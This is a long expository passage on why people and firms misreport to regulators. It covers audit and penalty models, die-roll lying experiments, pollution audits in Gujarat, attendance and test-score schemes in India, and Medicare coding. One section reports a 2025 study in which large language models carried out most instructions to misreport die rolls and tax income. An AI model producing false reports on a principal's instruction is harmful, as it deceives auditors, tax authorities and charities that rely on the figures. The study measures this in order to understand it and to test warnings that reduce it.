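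Arun Malik studied the same trade-off in a 1993 model where pollution depends partly on chance, audits are imprecise, and both audits and penalties are costly to society. According to Heyes's summary, a regulator that requires self-reporting needs fewer audits but punishes firms more often. Self-reporting is therefore most attractive when audits are expensive and penalties cost little to impose, as is usually true of fines. Otherwise it may not be worthwhile. Its value also depends on how accurate the audits are and how much effort the regulator wants firms to put into cutting pollution. *Self-reporting and market structure* (Rablen and Samuel, 2021) adds competition between firms. If the regulator controls only the fine and the chance of an audit, introducing self-reporting can raise or lower compliance, depending on how competitive the market is.

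### Penalties for the contents of a report and for silence

An authority that wants to be tougher on violations may raise the penalty for those that people disclose without raising the penalty for concealing them. This makes disclosure less attractive, whereas a higher penalty for concealment would make it more attractive.

| Penalty after confessing | Penalty after detection | Chance of detection | Average cost of silence | Violator's choice |
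|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 10 | Confess |
| 30 | 100 | 0.1 | 10 | Keep quiet |
| 30 | 300 | 0.1 | 30 | Confess |
| 30 | 100 | 0.3 | 30 | Confess |

The penalty for a reported violation is three times as high in the second row as in the first, but deterrence is no greater because violators switch to silence, where the average penalty is still 10. The authority also loses their reports. To make violators face an average penalty of 30 and still receive reports, it has to raise the penalty for silence or audit more often.

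Kaplow and Shavell suggest three reasons why real violators stay silent. The discount for confessing may be too small, and they believe it often is. Some violators underestimate the risk of being caught or don't know that they have broken a rule. Others have good reason to think nobody will find out. If the full penalty is 100, a factory that thinks it has a 2% chance of being caught will confess only if the penalty for confessing is 2 or less. If that penalty is 10, the violators who confess will mainly be those the authority was most likely to catch anyway.

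Some evidence comes from the United States, where the Environmental Protection Agency reduces punitive fines for firms that find, promptly disclose and correct their own violations. The agency presented the policy's record as a success. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared the disclosed violations with those detected by ordinary enforcement. The typical disclosed violation was relatively minor, and disclosures were more likely to concern reporting failures. This is consistent with a discount too small to persuade firms to disclose serious violations, but firms that audit themselves may also have fewer serious violations to disclose.

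Firms may also avoid looking for violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico describe firms as reluctant to audit themselves because the findings could be used against them, even though they could do it more cheaply and effectively than a regulator. Suppose a factory would pay 100 if caught hiding a known violation, but only 40 for one it hadn't known about. At a 10% chance of detection, hiding a known violation costs 10 on average, while an unknown one costs 4. If confession also costs 10, a factory that knew of a violation would be willing to report it, but it does better by never finding out. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2016), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, reach a similar result for laws that require people to disclose what they have learned. Stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting, but it also discourages people from looking for information, so the largest possible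 fine isn't always best.

### How a higher fine can lower compliance

The argument is stronger when a report also leads to a repair. *Truth or consequences* (Livernois and McKenna, 1999) models firms that must report whether they meet a pollution standard. Heyes explains the model with a machine that cleans a factory's emissions and sometimes gets unplugged, by accident or on purpose. If the factory reports this, it has to plug the machine back in, which costs money; otherwise the machine stays off until an inspector comes.

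Suppose staying silent about a breakdown costs the factory 10 on average, including any repair that an inspector would order, and an immediate repair costs 6. With a fine of 3 for the breakdown, reporting costs 9, so the factory reports it and repairs the machine. If the regulator raises the fine to 5, reporting costs 11, so the factory keeps quiet and goes on polluting. The higher fine may still make firms more careful to avoid breakdowns, so its overall effect depends on how many breakdowns it prevents and how many it leads firms to hide.

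Under conditions that Livernois and McKenna consider plausible, lower fines for non-compliance produce more compliance. Their working paper, *Truth or Consequences?* (1996), even concluded that a regulator can then reach a given level of total pollution at the lowest cost with no fine for non-compliance. This result still requires a penalty for false reports and a regulator with the power to order repairs. Heyes makes a similar case about oil spills. If the fine for a spill is very heavy, a tanker captain may say nothing and hope that nobody traces the oil, which delays the clean-up.

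### Why third-party reports are hard to falsify

An authority can often get information about a person from a third party. In rich countries, most tax revenue comes through employers, banks and pension funds that report people's incomes directly to the government. The American tax authority's 2012 compliance study estimated that people evaded tax on 56% of personal income with little or no such reporting, and on less than 5% where it was substantial. These are different kinds of income earned by different people, so third-party reporting may not explain the whole difference.

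An employer and an employee could still agree to report a lower wage and share the saved tax. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2015), in *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?*, ask why this rarely happens in large firms. They assume that a firm needs accurate books to run its business, that all N employees know the true figures, and that each has a small chance ε (epsilon) of revealing them. An employee might have a quarrel with the boss or a troubled conscience, or might hand an inspector the wrong file. In the model, the government discovers nothing without such a slip. The chance that at least one person reveals the books is

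p = 1 − (1 − ε)^N

The condition pF ≥ g still applies, but p now depends on the firm's own staff. The gain g is the evaded tax, and the penalty F is that tax plus a fraction θ (theta) of it, so the firm reports honestly when p(1 + θ) ≥ 1. Kleven and colleagues cap θ because courts expect punishment to fit the offence, and because honest mistakes are often hard to tell from deliberate evasion.

If each employee has a 1% chance of revealing the books and the fine is half the evaded tax, a firm will report honestly only when the chance that at least one employee reveals them reaches two thirds. In a firm with ten employees that chance is just under 10%, so the firm evades everything. Firms with more than about 110 employees report honestly, even though the fine is modest and the government does no random audits. In data from randomised audits in Denmark, Kleven and colleagues also found less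 evasion in firms with more employees.

If everyone can commit to silence, collusion works again, and firms of any size in the model report no income. Ordinary firms can't enforce such a promise, though organised crime sometimes can. Some governments make the promise even harder to keep by paying informers. The American tax authority offers them 15–30% of the tax it recovers in large cases.

A more realistic way to restore collusion is to keep the secret among a few people, since the number of employees matters less than how many of them see the misreported record. If each employee knows only whether his or her own pay is misreported, the firm can hide the pay of a limited number and report the rest correctly. With the same figures and equal salaries, it would do best to hide about 47 salaries, which is most of the payroll in a firm of 60 but a tiny share in a firm of 10,000. Kleven and colleagues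 think this fits the behavior of large companies, which report ordinary wages accurately and use illegal tax shelters that only a few accountants understand.

Third-party reports also cover only part of what the authority wants to know. Kleven and colleagues cite research from Ecuador in which taxpayers could offset the effect of third-party information by adjusting items that were harder to verify. For instance, a shop whose bank reports its card sales to the tax office can still exaggerate its expenses.

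### Auditors chosen and paid by the firms they audit

An outside auditor may not solve these problems, because in many markets the firm chooses the auditor, pays the fee and receives the report. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) lists financial accounts, credit ratings, food safety and carbon offsets as examples. The auditor then has its own version of pF ≥ g, where the gain g from a false report is the future business of a client who would otherwise go elsewhere, and the penalty F is whatever the auditor loses if someone discovers the falsehood.

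Suppose an auditor has 15 equally profitable clients, and one of them wants a false report. If the auditor refuses, it loses that client. If it agrees and a regulator discovers the false report, it loses its licence and all 15 clients. Refusing is therefore more profitable when the probability of discovery is above 1/15, or about 7%. An auditor with only one client does better by agreeing unless discovery is certain, because refusing would lose that client anyway.

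This seems to favour large auditors, but it assumes that the other 14 clients are content with honest reports. If all 15 want false ones, an auditor who refuses them all has no business left. Losing the licence is then no worse than being honest, so the regulator needs a further penalty to make honesty more profitable. Competition makes this harder because firms that want a favourable report can look for an auditor who will provide one, and an auditor who doesn't take proper measurements can charge less.

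The regulator can change the auditor's gain from a false report as well as the penalty for one. If the regulator assigns the auditors, a firm can't dismiss one for an unfavourable report. The regulator also has to fix the fee, or an auditor whom the firm can't dismiss could demand a high price for not writing a bad report. If auditors are paid from a central fund, they don't depend on the firm for money, and rechecking a random sample of their measurements raises q. Auditors who are paid above the market rate also lose more if they lose their licence. Duflo and colleagues tested these changes together in the Indian state of Gujarat, where auditors reported more truthfully and the plants reduced their pollution.

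## Laboratory experiments on lying for money

When nobody can check a report, p is zero and the condition pF ≥ g fails for any gain, so everyone who cares only about money should lie. Experimenters can easily create this situation by paying each participant according to a number that only the participant has seen.

### A die that nobody else sees

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2013), in *Lies in Disguise*, ran the best-known version with students in Zurich between 2004 and 2007. At the end of an unrelated experiment, each student rolled a six-sided die and typed the result into a computer. Reporting a number from 1 to 5 earned that many Swiss francs (a franc was then worth about $0.80), and a 6 earned nothing. The experimenters stayed out of the room. Only the first roll counted, but they asked students to roll several times, officially to check that the die was fair, so the die left on the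 desk didn't reveal the first roll.

A student who reports a 5 may have rolled a 5, so researchers can't identify individual liars with this design. But honest reports would be spread evenly, with about 16.7% at each payoff, and any departure from that shows how much the group lied.

| Payoff reported (francs) | Expected if honest | First attempt (389 students) | Second attempt (111 students) | Free choice, no die (34 students) |
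|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% | 6.4% | 4.5% | 0% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 7.2% | 3.6% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 11.6% | 5.4% | 0% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 12.6% | 9.0% | 0% |
| 4 | 16.7% | 27.2% | 25.2% | 11.8% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 35.0% | 52.3% | 85.3% |

Honest reports would have averaged 2.50 francs, and if every student had lied as much as possible, the average would have been 5 francs. On their first attempt the students averaged about 3.52 francs, so they took roughly 41% of the extra money they could have made by lying.

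The table also allows a rough estimate of how many participants were always honest and how many would always claim the maximum. An honest participant has a one in six chance of rolling a 6 and earning nothing. If nobody falsely reported a 6, the 6.4% who reported a payoff of zero imply that about 6 × 6.4%, or 39%, were honest whatever they rolled. Of all participants, 35.0% claimed the full five francs, about 18 percentage points more than chance would produce. Some of those who would always claim five francs did roll a 5, and including them brings the group's share to at most 22%.

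Most of the others lied by less than they could have, which is harder to explain. If a student always added two francs, a 2 would become a 4, but a real 4 would become a 5, the maximum, so 4s would be no more common than under honest reporting. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi use this kind of argument to reject models in which people weigh the money against a dislike of lying that depends on the amount gained. They suggest that people want to keep a good opinion of themselves, and that a claim of 4 is easier to pass off as honest than a claim of 5. A 4 probably looked honest to newcomers, since 61% of people who had never taken part failed to predict the excess of 4s when paid to guess the distribution of reports. Embarrassment about seeming greedy explains only a little of the restraint, because 29 of 34 students took all five francs when they could choose a payment without rolling a die.

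Students lied more the second time they took part. Among the 111 who came twice, the share claiming four or five francs rose from 52% to 77%, and the same calculation gives an honest share of 27% for the second occasion. Their first reports resembled those of students who came only once, so it's unlikely that liars were just keener to return. Many records in health care and regulation are reported every quarter or every year, and for those the students' second reports may be the better guide.

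The participants in Zurich were not unusually honest. In *Preferences for Truth-telling* (2019), Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond combined data from 90 experimental studies, covering more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries, and found that people on average gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. From their own further experiments, they concluded that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest. The first motive should persist even in complete privacy, while the effect of the second depends on what other people might find out.

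### Higher payments and the fear of exposure

If people weigh the money against their reluctance to lie, higher payments should produce more lies. In Zurich, tripling the payments made no clear difference, although that test had only about 80 students at each payment level. *Incentives and cheating* (Kajackaite and Gneezy, 2017) varied the payment more widely, from $1 to $50, with 75 participants in California at each level. In the first game, participants rolled a die in private and won the money if they reported a 5. In the second, called a mind game, they thought of a number before rolling the die and won if they reported a match. Even a hidden camera couldn't expose a liar in the second game, because only the participant knew the number.

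Since one participant in six is expected to win without lying, the share of losers who lied can be estimated by subtracting one sixth from the share who claimed to win, then dividing by five sixths.

| Prize | Claimed to win, die game | Losers who lied | Claimed to win, mind game | Losers who lied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 25% | 10% | 32% | 18% |
| $5 | 29% | 15% | 47% | 36% |
| $20 | 33% | 20% | 41% | 29% |
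| $50 | 23% | 8% | 49% | 39% |

Lying increased with the prize in the mind game but not in the die game. Kajackaite and Gneezy argue that each person has a fixed aversion to lying, and that the die game adds a fear of exposure that grows with the prize. A student might wonder whether someone offering $50 for a die roll can check it. On this account, the chance of being caught was zero in both games, but participants in the die game weren't sure of that.

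Each group had only 75 people, so the individual figures are rough, which may be why lying in the mind game was lower at $20 than at $5. The increase in lying with larger prizes was much clearer in a version Kajackaite and Gneezy added, in which a false claim took the prize away from another participant. Claimed wins rose from 28% at $1 to 49% at $50, so having a victim did little to restrain people. The researchers inferred the fear of being caught from the difference between the games and didn't measure it. They also cite an earlier telephone experiment that fits poorly with this explanation. Germans tossed coins at home and reported the outcome, and hardly anyone lied, though nobody could have seen the coins.

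Fear of exposure also affects the size of a lie. In *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie* (2018), Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel compared a version of the experiment in which the experimenter could later look up the true outcome with one in which the experimenter couldn't. The most common lie was to claim the maximum, but more people told smaller lies when the experimenter couldn't look. They may have told smaller lies to avoid suspicion. This wouldn't work against someone who knows the true number, so a liar who expects to be checked may as well claim the full amount. An authority that has only the reported figures should therefore expect many modest exaggerations, and will miss most of them if it investigates only the most extreme figures.

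### Leaving the lie to a machine

In a company or a hospital, the person who gains from a record often leaves someone else, or a piece of software, to produce it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested what this does to honesty. Their 597 American participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point reported. One group reported the rolls themselves, and about 95% of them were honest throughout. The others had to leave the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways:

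- Participants who wrote a rule for each number, such as "if the die shows 2, report 6", asked for honest reports about 75% of the time.
- About 50% were honest when they chose one of three sets of example reports to train the program on: an accurate set, one with some exaggeration, and one in which every report was a 6.
- Only about 15% were honest when they set a dial with seven positions, running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

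The results were almost the same in a second experiment, where people could choose whether to delegate. Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to how explicit the instructions have to be. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the program, without having to spell out the lie by writing "report 6" for a 2.

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, though. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so the researchers classed a participant who set it one step off as a cheat. The main findings held when they compared the reported numbers instead of these categories. The 95% also comes from a version in which the die appeared on the experimenters' own screen, which tends to make people more honest, and participants could earn at most 60 cents from the rolls.

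Köbis and colleagues then asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary English, both for a human agent and for a large language model. The participants described about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some dishonesty, and they asked for no more of it from the machine than from the human. The researchers gave four models the 55 instructions that asked a machine for the maximum lie. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 did so 79% of the time. Many of the human agents refused and reported the true rolls, although refusing cost them money.

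The gap between human agents and the models was smaller in a more realistic task, in which participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Human agents carried out roughly 25–40% of the instructions to cheat fully across the two tasks, while the models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die task.

The researchers also tried adding warnings to the models' instructions. A general reminder about fairness and integrity had little effect except on GPT-4, the oldest of the four models. The most effective warning told the model that it was not permitted to misreport die rolls under any circumstances, and it worked best at the end of the user's message. A manager who wanted dishonest reports would have no reason to add such a warning. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may comply more or less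 often.

### How far a die roll resembles a record

*Cheating in the Lab Predicts Fraud in the Field* (2016) finds that people who lie about die rolls for money are also more likely to dodge fares. The researchers stopped passengers as they got off public transport in a large French city, asked them about fare-dodging, and offered a new ticket to anyone who could show a validated one. The passengers also rolled a die in private and reported the result for money. Fare-dodgers who had just been fined were more honest about the die than other fare-dodgers, except when the researchers gave the task a context.

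Albertazzi (2021), in *Individual cheating in the lab*, found no such link. He designed a task that revealed whether each participant had cheated, and later gave the same people a chance to overstate their earnings from the experiment. More than half cheated in the task, but most didn't overstate their earnings. Among those who did, the amounts were similar whether or not they had cheated in the task. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because so few people misreported their earnings that there was little variation for any test to predict, and overstating one's pay to an experimenter is a different temptation from riding without a ticket.

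Neither study tested what would happen to an institution's records if the stakes rose. A die roll has one correct answer, so these experiments measure little besides false entries. A doctor who can defend both "infection" and "irritation" may feel none of the usual reluctance to lie when choosing the one that pays. If so, laboratory results would understate how much incentives change the figures. The Zurich design gave students a small excuse of this kind, since they could report a later roll instead of the first, but the instructions made clear which roll counted.

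Reluctance to lie is also a trait of individuals, and an organisation can get around it by giving the report to whoever minds lying least, or by dividing the work so that the manager sets a revenue target and the clerk follows a rule. But an organisation also has more people who might reveal the lie, as in the model of employers and tax. And a hospital, unlike a student who takes the money and leaves, will deal with the same payer next year and has a reputation to lose. The die experiments show only that many people will give up some money to avoid telling an outright lie, even when nobody can catch them.

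### The mileage forms

Shu, Mazar, Gino and colleagues seemed to have found a practical use for that reluctance. Their 2012 paper, *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient*, claimed that people report more honestly if they sign a declaration of honesty before filling in a form instead of afterwards. It described two laboratory experiments and a field experiment with an American car insurer, in which more than 13,000 customers had to report their current odometer readings. They had a reason to understate their mileage, because higher mileage could mean a higher premium. Customers who signed at the top of the form appeared to have driven about 2,400 more miles per car than those who signed at the bottom, a difference of roughly 10%.

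In 2020 the original team and two other researchers reported in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* that they had repeated one of the laboratory experiments with 1,235 people and found no effect. They had also gone back to the insurance data and noticed that the two groups' odometer readings already differed by about 15,000 miles before anyone signed. Random assignment of so many customers should have made the groups nearly equal.

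They released the data, and in August 2021 Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, who write the blog Data Colada, published an analysis begun by a group of anonymous researchers. The distances driven were spread evenly between 0 and 50,000 miles, with none higher, whereas most real drivers cluster around a typical distance and a few drive much further. Many of the earlier odometer readings were round numbers, as expected when people copy a dial by hand, but the later ones showed no rounding. Half of the earlier readings were in a different font, and each of these seemed to be a copy of another customer's reading with a random number of up to 1,000 miles added.

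The authors accepted that the data were fabricated, and the journal retracted the paper in September 2021. Dan Ariely, the only author who had dealt with the insurer, denied fabricating anything. The blog's writers later also reported signs of tampering in one of the paper's laboratory experiments.

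## Field experiments with audits and performance pay

In a field experiment, researchers can randomly vary the rewards or penalties tied to a record, or who checks it, in the workplaces that produce it. Most of the experiments below took place in India, and in most of them someone with no stake in the result also measured the quantity being reported.

### Factories and their auditors

Since 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that could pollute heavily have had to send the state pollution regulator a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year, for about a day each, to measure pollutants in its smoke and waste water. Under the rules, auditors who file false reports can lose their licences, no audit firm may keep the same client for more than three years in a row, and a factory that submits no audit can have its water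 and electricity cut off.

Regulators, auditors and factories all told Duflo and colleagues that the audits were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the area, cost about 40,000. So many auditors were probably skipping measurements and making up the results. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it hardly reviewed them.

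The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, the researchers changed the audit rules for a randomly chosen half. They picked each of these factories' auditors by lottery and paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

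Near the end of the second year, the colleges did the same back-checks at a sample of factories under the old rules, without warning those factories' auditors. The shares below are calculated from the researchers' estimates for all pollutants combined.

| Share of readings | Old rules: auditors | Old rules: back-checks | New rules: auditors | New rules: back-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At or below the legal limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
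| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 37% | 10% | 18% | 9% |

Under the old rules, about 29% of readings falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new rules cut that by roughly four fifths.

The auditors' readings under the old rules also bunched just below the limit. For airborne particles, 73% of them fell in a narrow band just under it, compared with 19% of the back-checks, and 59% of the back-checks were over the limit. The back-checks would have bunched in the same band if factories had cleaned their emissions only as much as the law requires. The back-checks also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported. An auditor who takes no measurements can't tell a clean factory from a dirty one, and can report a figure just under the limit for either.

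Advance notice of audits can't explain most of the gap between the auditors' readings and the back-checks. Factories knew when the auditor was coming, so some could have run their filters that day and switched them off afterwards, which would make even an honest auditor's readings lower than the back-checks. But factories under the new rules had the same notice, and their auditors' readings were much closer to the back-checks.

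Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new rules. The new rules therefore did more than attract more honest auditors. The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so we can't tell which mattered most, but reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. Firms that had recently been back-checked also became more accurate at factories under the old rules, perhaps because they guessed that those audits might be checked too.

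### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers had pollution measured at both groups of factories, including those that had never submitted an audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, and most of the fall was in water pollution. For one common measure of water pollution, a fifth of a standard deviation is about 40 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30. A few very dirty factories under the old rules account for part of the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

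The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, since nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest factories. According to the regulator's files, factories less than 50% over the limit received a closure warning or had their electricity cut off in under 10% of cases, while those more than ten times over did in more than 70%. An accurate report therefore put mainly the worst polluters at risk of these penalties, which may explain why the improvement was concentrated among them.

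Over the two years, the share of readings that auditors reported as within the limit was 15 percentage points lower under the new rules, even though the factories' pollution was falling. This happened because the gap between reported and actual pollution shrank by more than the pollution itself. Anyone who had only the audit reports would have wrongly concluded that the factories were getting worse.

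The reform did little about selective recording. In a typical year, about 30% of factories in each group submitted no audit, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty factories were among them, at least under the old rules. They estimate the new system's cost at $1,300 per factory and its benefits at $7,300, but describe these figures as far from definitive.

### Tax returns in Denmark

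The Gujarat reform made auditors less dependent on the factories, whereas tax authorities can often rely on reports from third parties. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), by Henrik Kleven and four colleagues, describes a Danish experiment that measured how much evasion remains when they do. The tax authority took a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers, thoroughly audited a random half and deliberately did not audit the rest. The auditors found almost no evasion on income that third parties had reported, but substantial evasion on income that taxpayers reported themselves. Overall evasion was modest because third parties report most Danish income.

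People weren't randomly assigned a kind of income, and a self-employed builder differs from a salaried clerk in more than how the tax office learns of their earnings. The authority ran a better test the following year, when it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. Both the letters and the earlier audits increased the income that people reported themselves, but neither affected income that third parties reported. If many employees had been hiding wages and hoping not to be caught, the threat should have led some of them to declare more. However, auditors may have missed cash wages in both years if neither employer nor employee recorded them.

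### Nurses' and teachers' attendance

Banerjee and Duflo cite surveys in India in which more than 24% of teachers and more than 40% of health workers were absent. Attendance is one of the simplest things an employer can record, and two experiments tied pay to records of it, with very different results.

*Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Glennerster and Duflo, 2008) describes a scheme to reduce absence among government nurses at village health posts in Udaipur, a district of Rajasthan. A non-governmental organisation kept time-stamped records of whether the nurses were at work, and the government took steps to punish the worst absentees. The scheme was extremely effective at first. After a few months, however, the local health administration let nurses claim more and more "exempt days", on which an absence didn't count against them. Eighteen months after it started, the scheme had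 no effect.

An exemption can raise a nurse's recorded attendance without changing the time stamps. Suppose a nurse should be at her post on 20 days and comes on 10, so her attendance is 50%. If her supervisor exempts 8 of the 10 missed days, she has attended 10 days out of 12, or 83%. Some exemptions may have been legitimate, since a nurse can have work elsewhere, and others may have covered ordinary absences. It is impossible to tell which from the time stamps. An exemption is relabelling if the supervisor can defend the reason for it and a false entry if there was no reason, but the nurse keeps her pay in both cases.

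The supervisors had little reason to refuse. In its summary, *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India*, the research network J-PAL concludes that getting nurses to work was a low priority for the local health administration, and that supervisors with any discretion over such a scheme will quickly undermine it. The summary also reports that even while more nurses were coming to work, no more patients came. Visitors found on average fewer than one patient at a health post, compared with two or three two years earlier. The nurses' attendance had really improved, but if the aim was to treat more people, the attendance figures overstated the scheme's early success.

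In the other experiment, reported in *Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2012), teachers proved their attendance each day with dated photographs, and their pay depended on how often they came. Absence fell by 21 percentage points compared with schools outside the scheme. Their pupils' test scores rose by 0.17 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 57th percentile. A teacher could have posed for the photographs and then done very little, so the test scores are the main evidence that the extra attendance was useful.

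The teachers' cameras and the nurses' time stamps both produced records that were hard to dispute. A more important difference between the experiments is that the teachers' pay followed a formula, while the nurses' supervisors could decide which absences counted. The nurses were also permanent government staff, while the teachers worked on short, renewable contracts in informal schools run by an NGO, and plenty of qualified people wanted their jobs. An NGO in that position can enforce a pay rule that a health department might be unwilling to enforce, so comparing the two experiments doesn't isolate the effect of supervisors' discretion.

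### Bonuses for test scores

Teachers can raise test scores in more ways than they can raise attendance figures. They can coach pupils for likely questions, keep weak pupils at home on the day of the test, or supply the answers. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports an experiment that offered teachers in government-run rural primary schools in the state of Andhra Pradesh bonuses based on how much their pupils' average scores improved. According to *Teacher Incentives in Developing Countries*, an early account of the experiment, the average bonus was only 3% of a year's pay, and the tests were administered independently rather than by the pupils' own teachers.

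After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher in language than pupils in comparison schools. Because drilling could also raise scores on a rewarded test, Muralidharan and Sundararaman looked separately at "mechanical" questions, which were close to textbook exercises, and "conceptual" questions, in which pupils had to use the same idea in an unfamiliar way. They report in the working paper that pupils in the bonus schools did better on both kinds. These pupils also did better in subjects for which their teachers received no bonus.

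In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, such a bonus could have drawn effort away from the other subjects, but here gains in the rewarded subjects seem to have helped students in the others. A child who reads better can also follow a science textbook, and a teacher who comes to work more prepared may teach everything better. These teachers had a lot of time and effort to spare, so the result may not hold where teachers already work long hours.

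Selective testing doesn't explain the gains either. PDEL's *teacher performance pay*, a summary from a research group at the University of California, San Diego, notes that pupils in bonus schools were no more likely to drop out of the sample than pupils elsewhere, and that the researchers found no evidence of gaming. Individual bonuses worked about as well as school-wide bonuses in the first year and better in the second. The bonuses were three times as cost-effective as giving schools an extra teacher or a grant for materials.

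### Official tests in the same country

In *Myths of Official Measurement*, Singh and Berg (2024) checked an official programme in Madhya Pradesh, India, in which teachers have tested more than six million pupils a year since 2011. They retested a sample of the pupils on a sample of the same questions under independent supervision. Achievement was about twice as high in the official data as in the retest. The national government's policy institute had praised the programme as a model of good practice, according to a book extract in ThePrint, an Indian news site. According to the same extract, all pupils officially scored over 60% in mathematics, while none scored above 40% in the retest. These figures seem too neat for individual children and may be averages.

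Forgetting over the few weeks between the two tests, or trying less hard on the second, seems unlikely to have halved children's scores on identical questions. Singh and Berg also found a smaller gap, within the same schools, in grades that used several versions of the test booklet and outside graders. Forgetting wouldn't depend on who marks the test. But using several booklets makes it harder to read one set of answers to the whole room, and an outside grader can't correct a pupil's answers as a favour to the school.

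In an earlier version of the paper, Singh (2020) reports that the inflation affected pupils at every level but was worst for the weakest. Subtracting the average inflation would therefore not correct the scores, as with the hospitals that differed in their ability to game, and a ministry would have trouble finding the children who most needed help.

Singh (2024) then tested a remedy in Andhra Pradesh, the state where the bonuses had worked. The experiment, described in *Improving Administrative Data at Scale*, compared tests on tablets with the usual paper tests in more than 2,400 schools. Paper tests supervised by teachers severely exaggerated achievement in both government and private schools, but Singh found no evidence of such distortion in the tablet tests.

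No large reward or penalty seems to have depended on these tests, and Singh stresses that records can be unreliable even without strong incentives. This is evidence against any simple rule that records become unreliable only when they start to matter. Frankel and Kartik's equation, in which the reporting gap is mβγ, is consistent with this. If a teacher can raise a score by pointing at the right answer, manipulation takes almost no effort, so m is very large and even a small β produces a big gap. That small β may reflect only a teacher's wish to avoid an awkward conversation with an inspector or to spare a child some embarrassment. In Singh's experiment, tablets kept scores reliable when little depended on them, but nobody has shown that they would do so if the same scores decided teachers' pay.

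The two sets of results from Andhra Pradesh also show how the bonuses could have gone wrong. If Muralidharan and Sundararaman had paid teachers according to the ordinary paper tests, scores in the bonus schools would probably still have risen, perhaps by more. But the researchers could not have known how much of the rise came from learning, and the teachers who helped students most during the test might have earned the largest bonuses.

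### Who had control over the figure

In the schemes that worked, the people who gained from a good figure couldn't easily produce it themselves, choose who produced it or decide what it left out. Outsiders ran the tests, a lottery assigned the auditors, and a camera and a pay formula left little to a headteacher's judgement. In Udaipur the nurses couldn't alter the time stamps, but their supervisors could excuse them, which was enough to make the scheme fail. The size of the stakes doesn't explain which schemes worked, since a bonus of 3% of pay improved learning, while official tests with little riding on them made pupils' achievement look twice as high as it was.

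These comparisons cover only a handful of schemes, which differ in many other ways. Only the Gujarat experiment randomized who controlled the measurement without changing the reporters' legal duties, and it raised fees at the same time. Singh's tablet experiment also changed how pupils took the test, and no bonus depended on the scores. Nobody ran the obvious experiment of paying two groups of teachers the same bonus and letting only one group run its own tests.

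Once the researchers leave, someone else has to protect the measurement. In Gujarat, the researchers drew the lottery and raised the money for the auditors' fees. A government that took over such a scheme would be asking its own officials to enforce a rule that makes their colleagues' lives harder. *Deal with the Devil* (2014), a set of slides on a scheme in India where the government itself monitored the attendance of health staff, illustrates the difficulty. Local health officers expected doctors to be present only half the time, and attendance played no part in how they ranked their staff. The slides conclude that monitoring and incentives can improve health, but they also report that other forms of corruption increased and that the scheme was hard to run and sustain, even though it had been the government's own idea.

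A short experiment can miss this kind of decay. If the researchers in Udaipur had stopped after the first few months, they would have reported a great success and missed the exempt days that appeared later. The Gujarat results and the main results on teacher bonuses each cover two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period the engineers who did the back-checks might begin to collude with the auditors, and the two sets of readings would then agree but both be wrong.

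## Health insurance coding under different payment rules

The United States pays for older people's health care under two sets of rules, and a recorded diagnosis affects payment far more under one of them. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors directly for each procedure, so the diagnosis rarely affects what a doctor earns. In Medicare Advantage, it pays a private insurer a fixed yearly amount for each member, and the amount is higher for members with more or worse recorded illnesses. Just over half of those eligible now choose a private plan. Because both systems operate in the same counties, researchers can compare how the same illnesses are recorded when diagnoses raise payments and when they rarely do.

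### From a diagnosis to a payment

The government pays more for sick members so that insurers have no reason to avoid them. Geruso and Layton (2015), in *Upcoding*, write the rule as

subsidy = base amount × risk score

The base amount is roughly what traditional Medicare spends on a person of typical health in the same county, which averaged about $10,000 a year in 2014. The risk score adds up points for age, sex and each group of recorded conditions. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs both systems, sets the points by measuring how much more traditional Medicare spends on people with each condition. It then scales the points so that the average person in traditional Medicare scores 1.0.

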